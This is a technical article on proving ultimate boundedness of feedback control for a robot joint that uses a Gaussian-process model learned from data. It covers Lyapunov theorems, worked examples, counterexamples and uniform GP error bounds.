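# Ultimate boundedness of feedback control with a learned model: Lyapunov proofs under bounded model error

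## Controlling a machine with a model learned from data

Learning-based control is the part of control engineering that builds controllers from measured data. A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors, and many controllers contain a mathematical model of the machine. Engineers usually derive the model from physics, but when the physics is too complicated or too poorly understood, they fit a model to data instead. Because the data are finite and noisy, the model is never exact, and a controller that relies on it usually cannot bring the machine's error to zero. Under suitable conditions, one can still prove that the error falls below a known limit and never exceeds it again, a property called ultimate boundedness. The proof combines a bound on the model's error with a Lyapunov function, a scalar measure of the machine's error that decreases as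 long as the error is large.

The demand for such proofs comes from applications where learned models would be most useful. Umlauft's (2020) doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Safe Learning Control for Gaussian Process Models*, gives the example of physical contact between humans and robots, which is hard to model from first principles and in which poor control can hurt someone. Engineers therefore hesitate to use learned models there, and Umlauft considers their caution justified.

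### One joint of a robot arm

Take a single joint of a robot arm, with a motor that turns it. The *state* of the joint is the set of numbers that, together with the future commands, fixes its future motion. Newton's law sets accelerations, so for a mechanical system the state consists of positions and velocities. Here that means the angle x₁ and the angular velocity x₂, which together form the state x. The *control input* u is what the controller can choose, in this case the motor's torque divided by the joint's inertia. Two differential equations, that is, equations for rates of change, describe the motion (a dot over a symbol means its rate of change in time):

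ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = f(x) + u

In the top line, velocity is the rate of change of angle. In the lower line, acceleration is the motor's contribution u plus f(x), which covers everything else that accelerates the joint, including gravity, friction and a load of unknown weight in the gripper. The engineer knows the form of the equations but not f. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) studies exactly this system and gives the basic version of the argument examined in the following sections. Writing u with no factor in front of it is a simplification that assumes the inertia is already known.

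The controller uses *feedback*, which means it repeatedly measures x, computes u from it, and applies u. The physical system, called the plant, and the controller form a closed loop. If the controller instead computed the whole sequence of torques in advance and played it back, the effects of small errors in f would accumulate because nothing would correct them.

A *reference trajectory* x_d(t) gives the desired joint angle at every moment, for instance a slow swing back and forth. The *tracking error* e has two components, which should ideally both go to zero: the angle error e₁ = x₁ − x_d and the velocity error e₂ = x₂ − ẋ_d.

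### Cancelling the part that is not wanted

If f were known, the problem would be easy. Choose

u = −f(x) + v

and the lower equation of motion becomes ẋ₂ = v. Gravity and friction have dropped out, and what is left is a linear system that any textbook method can steer through the new input v. This is *feedback linearization*. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, remarks that the derivation would be no harder for a robot with 100 joints, so long as its dynamics are known and its motors can produce every acceleration. For a whole arm the recipe goes by the name of computed-torque control. In the version that *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets out, the controller compensates the modelled gravity, Coriolis and centrifugal terms, accounts for the inertia, and lets a simple linear controller regulate the rest.

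For the single joint, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche pick the linear part as follows. They first merge the two components of the tracking error into one number, the *filtered error* r = λe₁ + e₂, where λ is a positive constant. Then they set

v = ẍ_d − k_c r − λe₂

with a positive *control gain* k_c. The term ẍ_d supplies the acceleration that the reference itself requires, and the other two push against the error.

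With exact cancellation, the velocity error changes at the rate ė₂ = ẋ₂ − ẍ_d = −k_c r − λe₂, and the angle error changes at the rate ė₁ = e₂. The filtered error therefore changes at the rate ṙ = λe₂ + ė₂ = −k_c r, because the two λe₂ terms cancel. So r decays exponentially, and a larger gain k_c makes it decay faster. The definition of r rearranges to ė₁ = −λe₁ + r, so the tracking error e₁ also decays to zero as r does.

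Now put an estimate f̂ in place of the unknown f, so that u = −f̂(x) + v. The same three steps give

ṙ = f(x) − f̂(x) − k_c r

The difference f(x) − f̂(x) is the *model error*. It acts on the joint like an external disturbance, while the feedback term −k_c r pushes back in proportion to how far off the joint is. If the model error were a constant d, the two would balance at r = d/k_c, and a joint commanded to hold a fixed position would come to rest d/(k_c λ) radians from its target. A proof is necessary because the model error changes as the joint moves.

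Cancellation has drawbacks even with a perfect model. Tedrake's example is Honda's walking robot ASIMO, which used high-gain feedback to override its natural dynamics and, adjusted for size, used roughly 20 times as much energy as a person walking on flat ground. Cancellation can also fail if a joint has no motor or a motor's torque limit is too low, because some accelerations are then impossible for any choice of u.

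### Estimating f with a Gaussian process

To estimate f, the engineer moves the joint and records the measured acceleration minus the command at a number of states x_i. By the equation of motion, this difference, y_i, equals f(x_i) plus measurement noise. Lederer and colleagues assume that the measured acceleration is noisy but the measured state is exact. They admit this assumption is debatable, but argue that accelerations in practice come from differencing other measurements, which adds far more noise than a direct reading contains.

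The task is then regression: find a function from noisy samples of it. A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, with the property that the function's values at any finite number of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Before any data arrive, the mean is usually zero everywhere, and a *kernel* k(x, x′) states how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. The common choice is the squared exponential kernel, for a single input variable

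k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Under this kernel, the function has almost the same value at two nearby points, and its values at two points many length scales ℓ apart are almost uncorrelated (Ebden, 2008, *Gaussian Processes for Regression*). The constant s sets how large the function's values typically are. Users normally choose s, ℓ and the noise level by maximizing the likelihood of the data.

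Conditioning this distribution on the measurements gives, at every state x, a Gaussian with mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of measurements, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each measured point, σ_n² the variance of the noise and I the identity matrix. The *posterior mean* μ(x) is the estimate f̂(x), and the *posterior standard deviation* σ(x) measures how uncertain that estimate is at state x. The formula for σ² does not contain y, so once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the uncertainty at x depends only on where the engineer took data.

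An example with two data points illustrates the formulas. Suppose the joint hangs like a pendulum without friction, and the true function, which the engineer does not know, is f = −sin x₁, where x₁ is the angle from the hanging position. The engineer has measured 0.10 at angle 0 and −0.80 at angle 1 (the true values are 0 and −0.84), and uses s = 1, ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

The kernel value between the two points is exp(−1/2) = 0.607. So K + σ_n² I has 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.607 off it, and its inverse has 1.549 on the diagonal and −0.930 off it. Multiplying the inverse by the measurements gives the weights 0.899 and −1.332, and the learned model is

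μ(x) = 0.899 k(x, 0) − 1.332 k(x, 1)

At the angle 0.5, halfway between the two data points, both kernel values are exp(−1/8) = 0.882. The mean is 0.882 × (0.899 − 1.332) = −0.38. The four entries of the inverse sum to 1.24, so the variance is σ² = 1 − 0.882² × 1.24 ≈ 0.036, and σ = 0.19. The same arithmetic at two other angles completes the table.

| Angle (rad) | Estimate μ | Standard deviation σ | True f | Model error f − μ |
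|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.38 | 0.19 | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| 2.0 | −0.69 | 0.74 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| −2.0 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The model is fairly accurate between the data points. At −2, two length scales from the nearest measurement, the estimate is close to the prior mean of zero and the standard deviation is close to its prior value of 1.

Suppose the controller uses this model with the gains k_c = 2 and λ = 1, which Lederer and colleagues use in their first simulation. When the target angle is 0.5, the joint sags by about 0.05 radians (3 degrees), but when the target is −2, it comes to rest about 0.40 radians (23 degrees) away. The controller and gains are the same in both cases, and the whole difference comes from where the engineer took measurements.

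### Why Gaussian processes, and what else there is

According to Umlauft, control engineers began using supervised learning to fit dynamics around 1990, at first mostly with neural networks. About ten years later, a comparison found that GPs modelled nonlinear systems about as well as neural networks, and better when training data were scarce. This matters a lot for physical machines, because collecting each data point takes time on the hardware. PILCO, a reinforcement learning method built on a GP model, learned to swing up a double pendulum from less than 100 seconds of experience.

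The main attraction of a GP, though, is σ(x), which measures how far to trust the estimate at each state and comes from the same calculation as the estimate. A stability proof needs a measure of this kind. Umlauft points out that a neural network takes less computation if all one wants is a function approximator, so the extra computation for a GP is justified only if σ is used. The time to fit a GP grows with the cube of the number of data points, and the data have to stay in memory because every prediction is computed from them. This soon becomes a problem for a robot that needs a prediction every few milliseconds.

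σ(x) is also not a guarantee by itself. It is correct only if the kernel is, and turning it into a bound that holds at all states at once requires a separate theorem. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates the dependence on the kernel with a car on bumpy ground that has measured only parts of the terrain. The GP's uncertainty band widens over the stretch without data if the kernel settings are well chosen, but with badly chosen settings the prediction can be wrong even where the band is narrow.

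The same tutorial also covers alternatives to the GP. Linear regression takes little computation and comes with error bounds on its coefficients, but someone must supply the right structure, either a linear system or a fixed set of nonlinear basis functions. Bayesian linear regression adds a probability distribution over the coefficients. Its computation grows only linearly with the amount of data, but it becomes overconfident if the basis functions are wrong. In the car example, it beats the GP when its basis functions match the periodic terrain, because it then predicts accurately across the gap. Neural networks are the most flexible, but reliable uncertainty estimates remain difficult to obtain, and proofs about them mostly rely on bounds on how fast the network's output can change with its input.

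*Physics-Informed Learning of Feedback-Linearizing Representations* (2026) learns the linearization instead of f, in the form of a change of coordinates in which the system behaves almost linearly. The tracking error is again ultimately bounded, with a radius that grows with the size of the leftover disturbance. GPs are still used, as in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization* (November 2026), which models each component of the unknown dynamics using a separate GP with a squared exponential kernel and obtains a high-probability bound on the model error.

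### Where this sits in learning-based control

The tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues marks ten years of invited sessions on learning-based control at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, the field's main annual meeting. There have been 30 sessions and 182 papers since 2016. The tutorial separates indirect methods, which fit a model and then design a controller around it, from direct methods, which design a controller from data without a model. Reinforcement learning, where a controller improves by trial and error, often uses no model either, and the tutorial lists the built-in guarantees of this model-free form as "none intrinsic".

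Feedback linearization with a GP is an indirect method and a fairly small part of the field. The tutorial's discussion of control with GPs is mostly about model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short way ahead at every step by solving an optimization problem. This approach can handle limits on torque or speed explicitly, but it has to carry the uncertainty forward through the whole plan, usually by approximation, and guaranteeing stability takes additional assumptions that are often hard to satisfy in practice. The tutorial covers Lyapunov-based tracking control in a couple of sentences. That method is simpler, because the controller is a single formula and the learning enters the analysis through one term, f(x) − f̂(x).

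Schoellig and colleagues describe two ways to handle such a term. The analyst can treat it as a disturbance of limited size or give it a probability distribution. The argument examined here combines the two. It uses probability theory to derive a limit on the model error that holds with, say, 99 percent confidence, then treats the error as an arbitrary disturbance within that limit. The question is then how far from its reference the machine can end up under the equation ṙ = f(x) − f̂(x) − k_c r if the model error stays within a known bound wherever the machine goes.

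## What ultimate boundedness means and how a Lyapunov function proves it

Suppose for now that the model error of the robot joint never exceeds a known number d̄, whatever the joint does. The filtered error then obeys

ṙ = −k_c r + d, with |d| ≤ d̄

where d is the model error at each moment. The engineer knows nothing more about d. It could be constant, swing back and forth or jump, and a guarantee has to hold in all of these cases. Solving the equation for the least favourable d gives a limit on the filtered error at time t:

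|r(t)| ≤ d̄/k_c + (|r(0)| − d̄/k_c) exp(−k_c t)

With k_c = 2, d̄ = 1 and a start at r = 10, r is at most 0.5 + 9.5 exp(−2t). This bound falls below 0.6 after about 2.3 seconds but never reaches 0.5. If d always equals 1, r equals this bound at all times, so it also stays above 0.5. The table gives the time after which r is certain to stay within a given level.

| Level | Time from r = 10 | Time from r = 1000 |
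|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 s | 3.8 s |
| 0.6 | 2.3 s | 4.6 s |
| 0.51 | 3.4 s | 5.8 s |
| 0.501 | 4.6 s | 6.9 s |
| 0.5 | never, if d = 1 throughout | never, if d = 1 throughout |

Every level above d̄/k_c = 0.5 can be reached from any starting point. The starting point affects only how long this takes, and starting a hundred times further away adds only 2.3 seconds.

In the Lehigh University lecture slides *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, Schuster (2024) works through the same calculation for ẋ = −x + δ sin t and gets a limit of δ. The solution settles into an oscillation of amplitude δ/√2, about 0.71δ, so the limit is loose for this disturbance. The limit can't be smaller because it also covers a constant disturbance of size δ, which holds the state at δ.

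### The definition

Write ‖e‖ for the length of the tracking error, √(e₁² + e₂²) for the joint. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, call the tracking error *ultimately bounded* if there is a number b > 0 such that for every starting radius a > 0 there is a time T, which may depend on a and b, with

‖e(t₀)‖ ≤ a implies ‖e(t)‖ ≤ b for all t ≥ t₀ + T

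The number b is the *ultimate bound*. The same b must work for every starting radius a, and only T may grow with a. If b could depend on a, a mass on a frictionless spring, ẍ = −x, would count as ultimately bounded, even though it oscillates forever at its initial amplitude. Each of its solutions is bounded, but no single b works for all of them. The example comes from Yoshizawa's *Note on the boundedness and the ultimate boundedness of solutions* (1955), one of the papers that established the subject.

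Textbooks add two qualifiers. The property is *uniform* if T does not depend on the start time t₀. Lederer and colleagues omit the word, but their T depends only on a and b, so their property is uniform too. Yoshizawa's example of a system without uniformity is ẋ = −x/(1 + t), whose feedback weakens over time. The state still falls below any positive level, but going from 10 to 1 takes 9 seconds if the motion starts at t₀ = 0 and 900 seconds if it starts at t₀ = 99. An engineer who doesn't know t₀ therefore cannot guarantee any limit on the waiting time.

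The property is *global* if a can be arbitrarily large, and *local* if it holds only for a below some limit c. For example, it is only local for the system ẋ = −x + x³ + d with |d| ≤ 0.1. The cubic term is small near zero, and every state that starts within 0.94 of zero ends up within about 0.10 of it. If the state starts at 0.95, a constant disturbance of 0.1 drives it to infinity.

### How it differs from stability

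Ordinary stability is a property of an equilibrium, a state that the system never leaves once it is there. An equilibrium is *stable* if trajectories stay as close to it as desired when they start close enough, and *asymptotically stable* if they also converge to it. With a persistent model error, a joint that starts exactly on its reference usually drifts away from it. The state e = 0 is then not an equilibrium, so neither notion applies.

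Ultimate boundedness does not determine how the state behaves within the radius b. The van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a self-sustaining electrical circuit, is globally ultimately bounded, but its equilibrium at zero is unstable and every other trajectory converges to a cycle of amplitude about 2. If zero is instead globally and uniformly asymptotically stable, any positive b is an ultimate bound.

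The definition also doesn't limit how large a solution can get before time t₀ + T. Yoshizawa describes a two-dimensional system in which every solution eventually dies away, but solutions from the same starting radius can first reach arbitrarily high peaks, depending on the starting direction. Yoshizawa therefore suggests adding a limit on the peaks to the definition. A robot that works next to a person also needs that limit, and the Lyapunov proof below provides it without extra work.

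*Input-to-state stability* (ISS), which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, describes how the error depends on the size of the disturbance. The error must satisfy

‖e(t)‖ ≤ β(‖e(t₀)‖, t − t₀) + γ(largest ‖d‖ so far)

where β grows with the starting error and fades to zero with time, and γ is a continuous, increasing function with γ(0) = 0. For the filtered error of the joint, the fading term is |r(t₀)| exp(−k_c (t − t₀)) and γ(s) = s/k_c. Schoellig and colleagues give the same definition for systems that move in discrete time steps. (Random disturbances of unlimited size need a different definition, based on averages.)

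ISS implies ultimate boundedness, because if |d| never exceeds d̄, any b above γ(d̄) is an ultimate bound. The converse is false, as a joint with a torque limit shows. Suppose the feedback is −2r, limited to the range from −1 to 1. If |d| never exceeds 0.5, r moves towards zero at 0.5 per second or faster whenever the feedback is saturated, and every level above 0.25 is an ultimate bound from any start. But a constant disturbance of 1.1 exceeds the largest possible feedback, so r grows without limit. The joint is therefore globally ultimately bounded for d̄ = 0.5 but not input-to-state stable, because ISS requires a finite γ(s) for every disturbance size s.

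### The Lyapunov theorem

The scalar equation has an explicit solution, but the error equation of a robot arm does not. Lyapunov's method doesn't require one. It uses only the rate at which a scalar function V of the error changes along trajectories. The standard version for ultimate boundedness is Theorem 4.18 in Hassan Khalil's textbook *Nonlinear Systems*, which Schuster reproduces. Let the error obey ė = F(t, e), and let V(t, e) be a continuously differentiable function. The theorem has three conditions.

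1. For all times and all errors with ‖e‖ ≤ R, V lies between two growing functions of the error: α₁(‖e‖) ≤ V(t, e) ≤ α₂(‖e‖). Both functions are continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero.
2. Within the same range, whenever ‖e‖ ≥ μ, V falls at a definite rate: V̇ ≤ −W(e), where W is continuous, positive except at zero, and does not depend on time. Here V̇ means ∂V/∂t + (∂V/∂e) F(t, e), the rate of change along a trajectory.
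3. The inner radius μ is small compared with R, in the sense that α₂(μ) < α₁(R).

Then for every start with α₂(‖e(t₀)‖) ≤ α₁(R) there is a time T after which

‖e(t)‖ ≤ α₁⁻¹(α₂(μ))

Until then, a function that decays over time bounds the error, as it would for an asymptotically stable system. If the first two conditions hold for every e and α₁ grows without bound, the result is global and μ can be any size. When μ = 0, the theorem reduces to the standard theorem for asymptotic stability.

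For the filtered error, take V = r²/2. Then

V̇ = r ṙ = −k_c r² + r d ≤ −k_c |r| (|r| − d̄/k_c)

The right-hand side is negative when |r| exceeds d̄/k_c. V may grow when r is close to zero, because the disturbance is stronger than the feedback there. To get a definite rate, we can choose μ slightly larger than d̄/k_c, say 0.6 instead of 0.5. For |r| ≥ 0.6, V falls at a rate of at least 0.2|r|, and since V depends only on |r|, the ultimate bound is 0.6. The same argument works for any μ above 0.5, so it reproduces the levels in the table without solving the equation.

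### The proof in words

The argument follows the outline in the University of Illinois' *ECE 528, Spring 2021 Homework 4*. It relies on one *level set*, the set of errors where V is at most ρ = α₂(μ).

This level set contains the ball ‖e‖ ≤ μ, because V is at most α₂(μ) in the ball. A trajectory inside the level set cannot leave it. To leave, it would have to cross the boundary, where V = ρ, to higher values of V. Every boundary point has ‖e‖ ≥ μ, since otherwise V would be below α₂(μ) there. V decreases along trajectories at such points, so the crossing is impossible.

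It remains to show that trajectories starting further out reach the set where V ≤ ρ. Suppose V starts at c > ρ. While V is between ρ and c, the error has length between μ and α₁⁻¹(c), so it lies in a closed, bounded shell. The lower bound on V's rate of decrease is continuous and positive, so it has a positive minimum w on this shell. V therefore falls by at least w per second and reaches ρ within (c − ρ)/w seconds. The shell and w depend on the starting point only through c, so this time limit does not depend on t₀.

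Inside the level set, α₁(‖e‖) ≤ V ≤ α₂(μ), and inverting α₁ gives the ultimate bound. The third condition of the theorem keeps the error within the radius R where the inequalities hold. The peak error before time T is also bounded, because V never exceeds its starting value before the error enters the level set. If the error starts outside the level set with norm at most a, its norm never exceeds α₁⁻¹(α₂(a)).

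The trap argument relies on trajectories being continuous. In discrete time, a trajectory can "hop" across a boundary in a single step, as the Illinois problem set notes. For digital controllers, which update their command at fixed intervals, it is therefore not enough that V decreases outside the ball, since one step from inside the ball might land far outside the level set. The discrete-time ISS theorem that Schoellig and colleagues state avoids this problem by limiting the change in V everywhere to at most −α₃(‖e‖) + σ(‖d‖) per step, where α₃ and σ are again growing functions and the σ term limits the size of any hop.

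### Why the bound is larger than the ball

The ultimate bound can be larger than μ, even though V decreases everywhere outside the ball of that radius. V and ‖e‖ measure the error differently, so ‖e‖ can grow while V falls. This happens with the joint even when the model is perfect. Suppose the joint starts with an angle error of 1 and no velocity error, and λ = 1. The controller has to build up speed to bring the joint back, and that speed counts as velocity error. As a result, ‖e‖ rises by about 1 percent before it shrinks if k_c = 2, and by nearly 18 percent if k_c = 10.

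So a trajectory can leave the ball again, but it cannot leave the smallest level set that contains the ball. Once the trajectory has entered the ball, V never exceeds its maximum over the ball, because V decreases whenever the trajectory is outside. A smaller level set would not guarantee this, because it would leave out some points of the ball, and the theorem's conditions do not prevent a trajectory from reaching those points.

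For the common choice V = eᵀPe, where P is a symmetric positive definite matrix, level sets are ellipses (ellipsoids in higher dimensions). If λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P, then

λmin ‖e‖² ≤ V ≤ λmax ‖e‖²

and the formula α₁⁻¹(α₂(μ)) becomes μ √(λmax/λmin). Geometrically, the ellipse touches the ball along its short axis and sticks out along its long axis.

The joint with k_c = 2 and λ = 1 gives a sense of the cost. Its two error components obey ė₁ = e₂ and ė₂ = −2e₁ − 3e₂ + d. A standard recipe, which Lederer and colleagues also use in 2021, picks P such that V̇ equals −‖e‖² when d = 0. Here this leads to

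V = 1.25 e₁² + 0.5 e₁e₂ + 0.25 e₂²

V̇ = −‖e‖² + 0.5 (e₁ + e₂) d

Since |e₁ + e₂| is at most √2 ‖e‖, V falls whenever ‖e‖ exceeds 0.71 d̄. The eigenvalues of P are 1.31 and 0.19, and the square root of their ratio is 2.62, so for d̄ = 1 any number above 1.85 is an ultimate bound. The ellipse is stretched mostly in the direction of velocity error.

Because this system is linear, solving it directly shows how conservative the Lyapunov bound is. In the long run, neither component of e can exceed 0.5, so ‖e‖ is at most 0.71. The Lyapunov bound is therefore at least 2.6 times too large. Part of the excess comes from drawing a ball around the region where V might rise. Lederer and colleagues instead use the smallest level set of V that contains this region, which lowers the bound from 1.85 to 1.72 in this example. The rest comes from the shape of V, and a better P can reduce it.

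### When V falls forever and the error stays large

The second condition asks for V̇ ≤ −W(e), which is more than V̇ < 0. The difference looks like a technicality, but dropping it makes the theorem false. Take

ẋ = −x/(1 + t)², with V = x²/2

V̇ is −x²/(1 + t)², which is negative at all times for every x except zero. The solution for a start at t = 0 is

x(t) = x₀ exp(−t/(1 + t))

and it converges to x₀/e, where e is here the number 2.718. A state that starts at 10 decreases forever and never gets below 3.68. If the claimed region B is |x| ≤ 1, V decreases everywhere outside B, and still the state never arrives. Starting from 1000, it stops at 368, so there is no ultimate bound of any size.

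Feedback with a gain of 1/(1 + t)² fades too quickly to bring the state down to every positive level, because the integral of the gain over all future time is finite. With a gain of 1/(1 + t), as in Yoshizawa's example, the state reaches every positive level but takes longer the later it starts. With a constant gain, the time it takes does not depend on t₀. The theorem excludes both fading gains because it requires that W not depend on time.

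V has to be bounded from above for a similar reason. For ẋ = −x/(1 + t), Yoshizawa constructs the function V = (1 + t)(x² − R) + 1, with a positive constant R. Its rate of change is −x² − R, so V decreases at a rate of at least R. But the later the start, the larger the initial V and the longer it takes to come down. The first condition rules out this V because no time-independent α₂(‖x‖) can bound it from above.

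The weak condition appears in the literature on learned models. A lemma in the appendix of the 2019 paper by Lederer and colleagues states that a system is globally ultimately bounded to a set B if V̇ < 0 everywhere outside B. The lemma requires no rate of decrease, and B need not be a level set, so the x₀/e example and the trajectories that leave a ball are both counterexamples. Their 2021 article replaces B with a level set of V and restricts the starting states. The new lemma still requires only V̇ < 0, so the rate has to come from the particular V. If a constant d̄ bounds the model error, V = r²/2 provides such a rate, because it falls at a rate of at least k_c |r| (|r| − d̄/k_c), which does not depend explicitly on t.

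If the error equation does not depend explicitly on time, as when a joint holds a fixed angle, V̇ < 0 is enough to provide a rate. V̇ is then a continuous function of the error alone, so its largest value on a closed shell of finite size is still below zero. As Fakhari (2024) notes in *Stability for Non-Autonomous Systems*, explicit time dependence enters robot control when the task is to follow a moving trajectory, and also when an adaptive controller changes its parameters during operation. In tracking, the unknown function f depends on the state x, which is the reference plus the error. The same error of 0.1 radians therefore gives a different value of f, and a different model error, depending on where the reference is. In the two-point example of the first section, the model error was −0.10 at an angle of 0.5 and 0.80 at an angle of −2. A reference that moves between these angles makes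 V̇ vary over time even if e stays the same, so the proof needs a rate that holds at every moment.

### From periodic solutions to uncertain machines

Ultimate boundedness began as a question about differential equations. Taro Yoshizawa, at Kyoto University, wanted to prove that certain nonlinear second-order equations have periodic solutions, and a theorem by José Luis Massera let him do so if he could show that solutions remain bounded. Yoshizawa's 1955 paper treats boundedness and ultimate boundedness as counterparts of stability and asymptotic stability, except that stability concerns small deviations and boundedness large ones. Its central result uses the same kind of function as the theorem above, one that tends to infinity with the distance from zero, has an upper bound independent of time, and decreases at a definite rate outside some ball.

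Yoshizawa also proved a converse. If the equation is smooth enough and periodic in time, and its solutions are bounded and ultimately bounded, then a function with these properties must exist. He constructs it by integrating a penalty G along the solution from its present state over all future time, where G is zero inside the ultimate bound and grows outside it. As time passes, less of the integral remains, so the function falls at exactly the rate G. For such systems, a Lyapunov proof of ultimate boundedness therefore always exists. The method can still fail in practice because, as Schuster remarks about converse theorems in general, they do not provide a way to find V. Building Yoshizawa's function requires knowing the solutions, which Lyapunov's method is meant to avoid.

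Joseph LaSalle and Solomon Lefschetz brought the idea closer to engineering in their 1961 book on Lyapunov's direct method, under the name *practical stability*. A system can be mathematically unstable and still oscillate so close to the desired state that its performance is acceptable. An asymptotically stable system can be useless in practice if only tiny deviations die out.

In this early work the equation was given. Corless and Leitmann (1981), in *Continuous state feedback guaranteeing uniform ultimate boundedness for uncertain dynamic systems*, instead designed feedback that brings every response into an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of zero and keeps it there. They assumed that the engineer knows only the set of values the uncertain elements can take.

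The word "continuous" in their title responds to an older approach that used discontinuous feedback. For the filtered error, one could add a term that pushes with strength d̄ against the sign of r:

ṙ = −2r − d̄ sign(r) + d

The extra term outweighs any admissible d, so r converges to zero, but the command now jumps each time r changes sign. The textbook GlobalSpec's *Systems and Control* notes that such rapid switching tends to excite high-frequency vibrations in the plant. A boundary layer makes the feedback continuous by replacing sign(r) with r/ε within a small distance ε of zero. Exact convergence is then lost, but r is still ultimately bounded. With d̄ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gain inside the layer is 2 + 10 = 12, and |r| eventually stays below any level above 1/12, about 0.083, compared with 0.5 without the extra term. A thinner layer reduces this bound further but makes the command steeper.

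Barmish, Petersen and Feuer, in *Linear ultimate boundedness control of uncertain dynamical systems*, described the aim as a kind of game in which the state must end up in a region chosen in advance, however "nature" selects the uncertainty. When the region is a small neighbourhood of zero, they consider this equivalent to asymptotic stability for practical purposes. The remaining error can sometimes be eliminated. Qu, in *Asymptotic Stability Of Controlling Uncertain Dynamical-Systems*, proposed continuous controllers that achieve full asymptotic stability when the nominal system is uniformly asymptotically stable and a known function of the state bounds the size of the uncertainty.

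All of these designs require someone to supply a bound on the uncertainty. In the 1980s, an engineer typically chose it by judging tolerances, such as the heaviest load a gripper might carry. With a learned model, the bound has to come from the data.

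## How large the error of the learned model can be

A GP provides error bars that resemble the bound the Lyapunov proof needs. If the GP's assumptions hold, the unknown value f(x) at a given state x lies within 2.58 σ(x) of the estimate μ(x) with probability 99 percent. In the two-point pendulum example, this interval is ±0.49 at an angle of 0.5 and ±2.5 at an angle of −2.

The 99 percent applies to a single state chosen in advance. The errors at two states many length scales apart are almost independent, so their intervals can fail separately. With 100 such states, the probability that all 100 intervals hold is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. A moving joint passes through infinitely many states, and it doesn't visit them at random, because the model error helps determine where it goes. In the trap argument, the joint can leave the level set if the model error is larger than assumed on just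 one stretch of the set's boundary.

The proof therefore needs a function η(x) that limits the error at all states at once. In symbols, a pointwise interval satisfies

for every x: P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

and a *uniform error bound* on a set X satisfies

P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) for every x in X ) ≥ 1 − δ

Data alone cannot bound the learned model's error, because f could have a narrow spike between two measurements. Most of the proofs therefore assume either that f has limited size and roughness or that f is a random draw from the GP's prior distribution.

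### Limiting the norm of the function

The earliest of these bounds comes from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), which studies a problem outside control. Its algorithm is meant to collect high values of an unknown function by repeatedly picking a point and observing a noisy value there. It always picks the point where μ(x) plus a multiple of σ(x) is largest. Pointwise intervals don't suffice here either, because the algorithm picks points for their high upper limits.

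The assumption concerns a space of functions that belongs to the kernel, the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). Its basic members are weighted sums of kernels centred at points z_i,

f(x) = Σ a_i k(x, z_i), with ‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j)

and the rest are limits of such sums. The number ‖f‖ is the *RKHS norm*. The model learned from two data points, 0.899 k(x, 0) − 1.332 k(x, 1), is itself such a sum, with a norm of 1.06.

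The norm grows with the function's size and roughness. With the squared exponential kernel and s = 1, a function that goes from 1 to −1 over three length scales has a norm of at least 1.4. The same change over one length scale requires a norm of at least 2.3, and over a tenth of a length scale, at least 20. Assuming ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known B therefore rules out narrow spikes.

To see how a norm bound limits the error, write the estimate as a weighted sum of the measurements, μ(x) = Σ h_i(x) y_i. The weights h(x) = (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x) come from the GP formula. Each measurement is y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, where ε_i is noise, so

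f(x) − μ(x) = [ f(x) − Σ h_i(x) f(x_i) ] − Σ h_i(x) ε_i

The bracket is the error that would remain if the same weights were applied to perfect measurements. In an RKHS, f(x) is the inner product of f with the kernel centred at x, so the bracket is the inner product of f with one fixed function. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its absolute value is at most B times that function's norm, and the norm is at most σ(x). This part of the bound, Bσ(x), holds at every state and involves no probability.

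The noise sum is harder to bound because its weights change with x. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, bound it by σ(x) times a random number that summarizes all the noise and does not depend on x. A bound on this number therefore bounds the noise sum at all states at once. They show that the number is small with high probability when the noise is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R.

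### Information gain and the size of the factor

How large the random number can get depends on how much the measurements reveal about f. The *information gain* of a set of measurements is the reduction in uncertainty about f that they bring, and for a GP it equals

G = ½ log det(I + K/σ_n²)

In the pendulum example, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, one measurement has a gain of 2.31. A second measurement raises the total to only 2.65 if it is taken at the same angle, but to 4.39 if it is taken one radian away and 4.62 if it is taken far away.

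Srinivas and colleagues needed a bound before any data arrived, so they used the largest gain G_N that any N measurements could have. Their error bound is √β σ(x) with

β = 2B² + 300 G_N log³(N/δ)

for noise of limited size. Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced the factor in front of σ(x) to B + R √(2(G_N + 1 + log(1/δ))), which removes the 300 and the cubed logarithm.

Both formulas depend on G_N, which is hard to compute. Finding the most informative set of N points is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact search. Srinivas and colleagues show that always measuring where σ(x) is largest achieves at least 63 percent of the maximum gain, so 1.58 times the gain from this procedure is a valid upper limit. They call that calculation laborious and mostly rely on growth rates instead. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, G_N grows no faster than (log N)^(d+1). A growth rate without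 its constant is enough to prove that an algorithm eventually succeeds, but a numerical bound on how far a robot arm can stray requires the constant. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), a later work on these growth rates, still describes bounding the gain as challenging.

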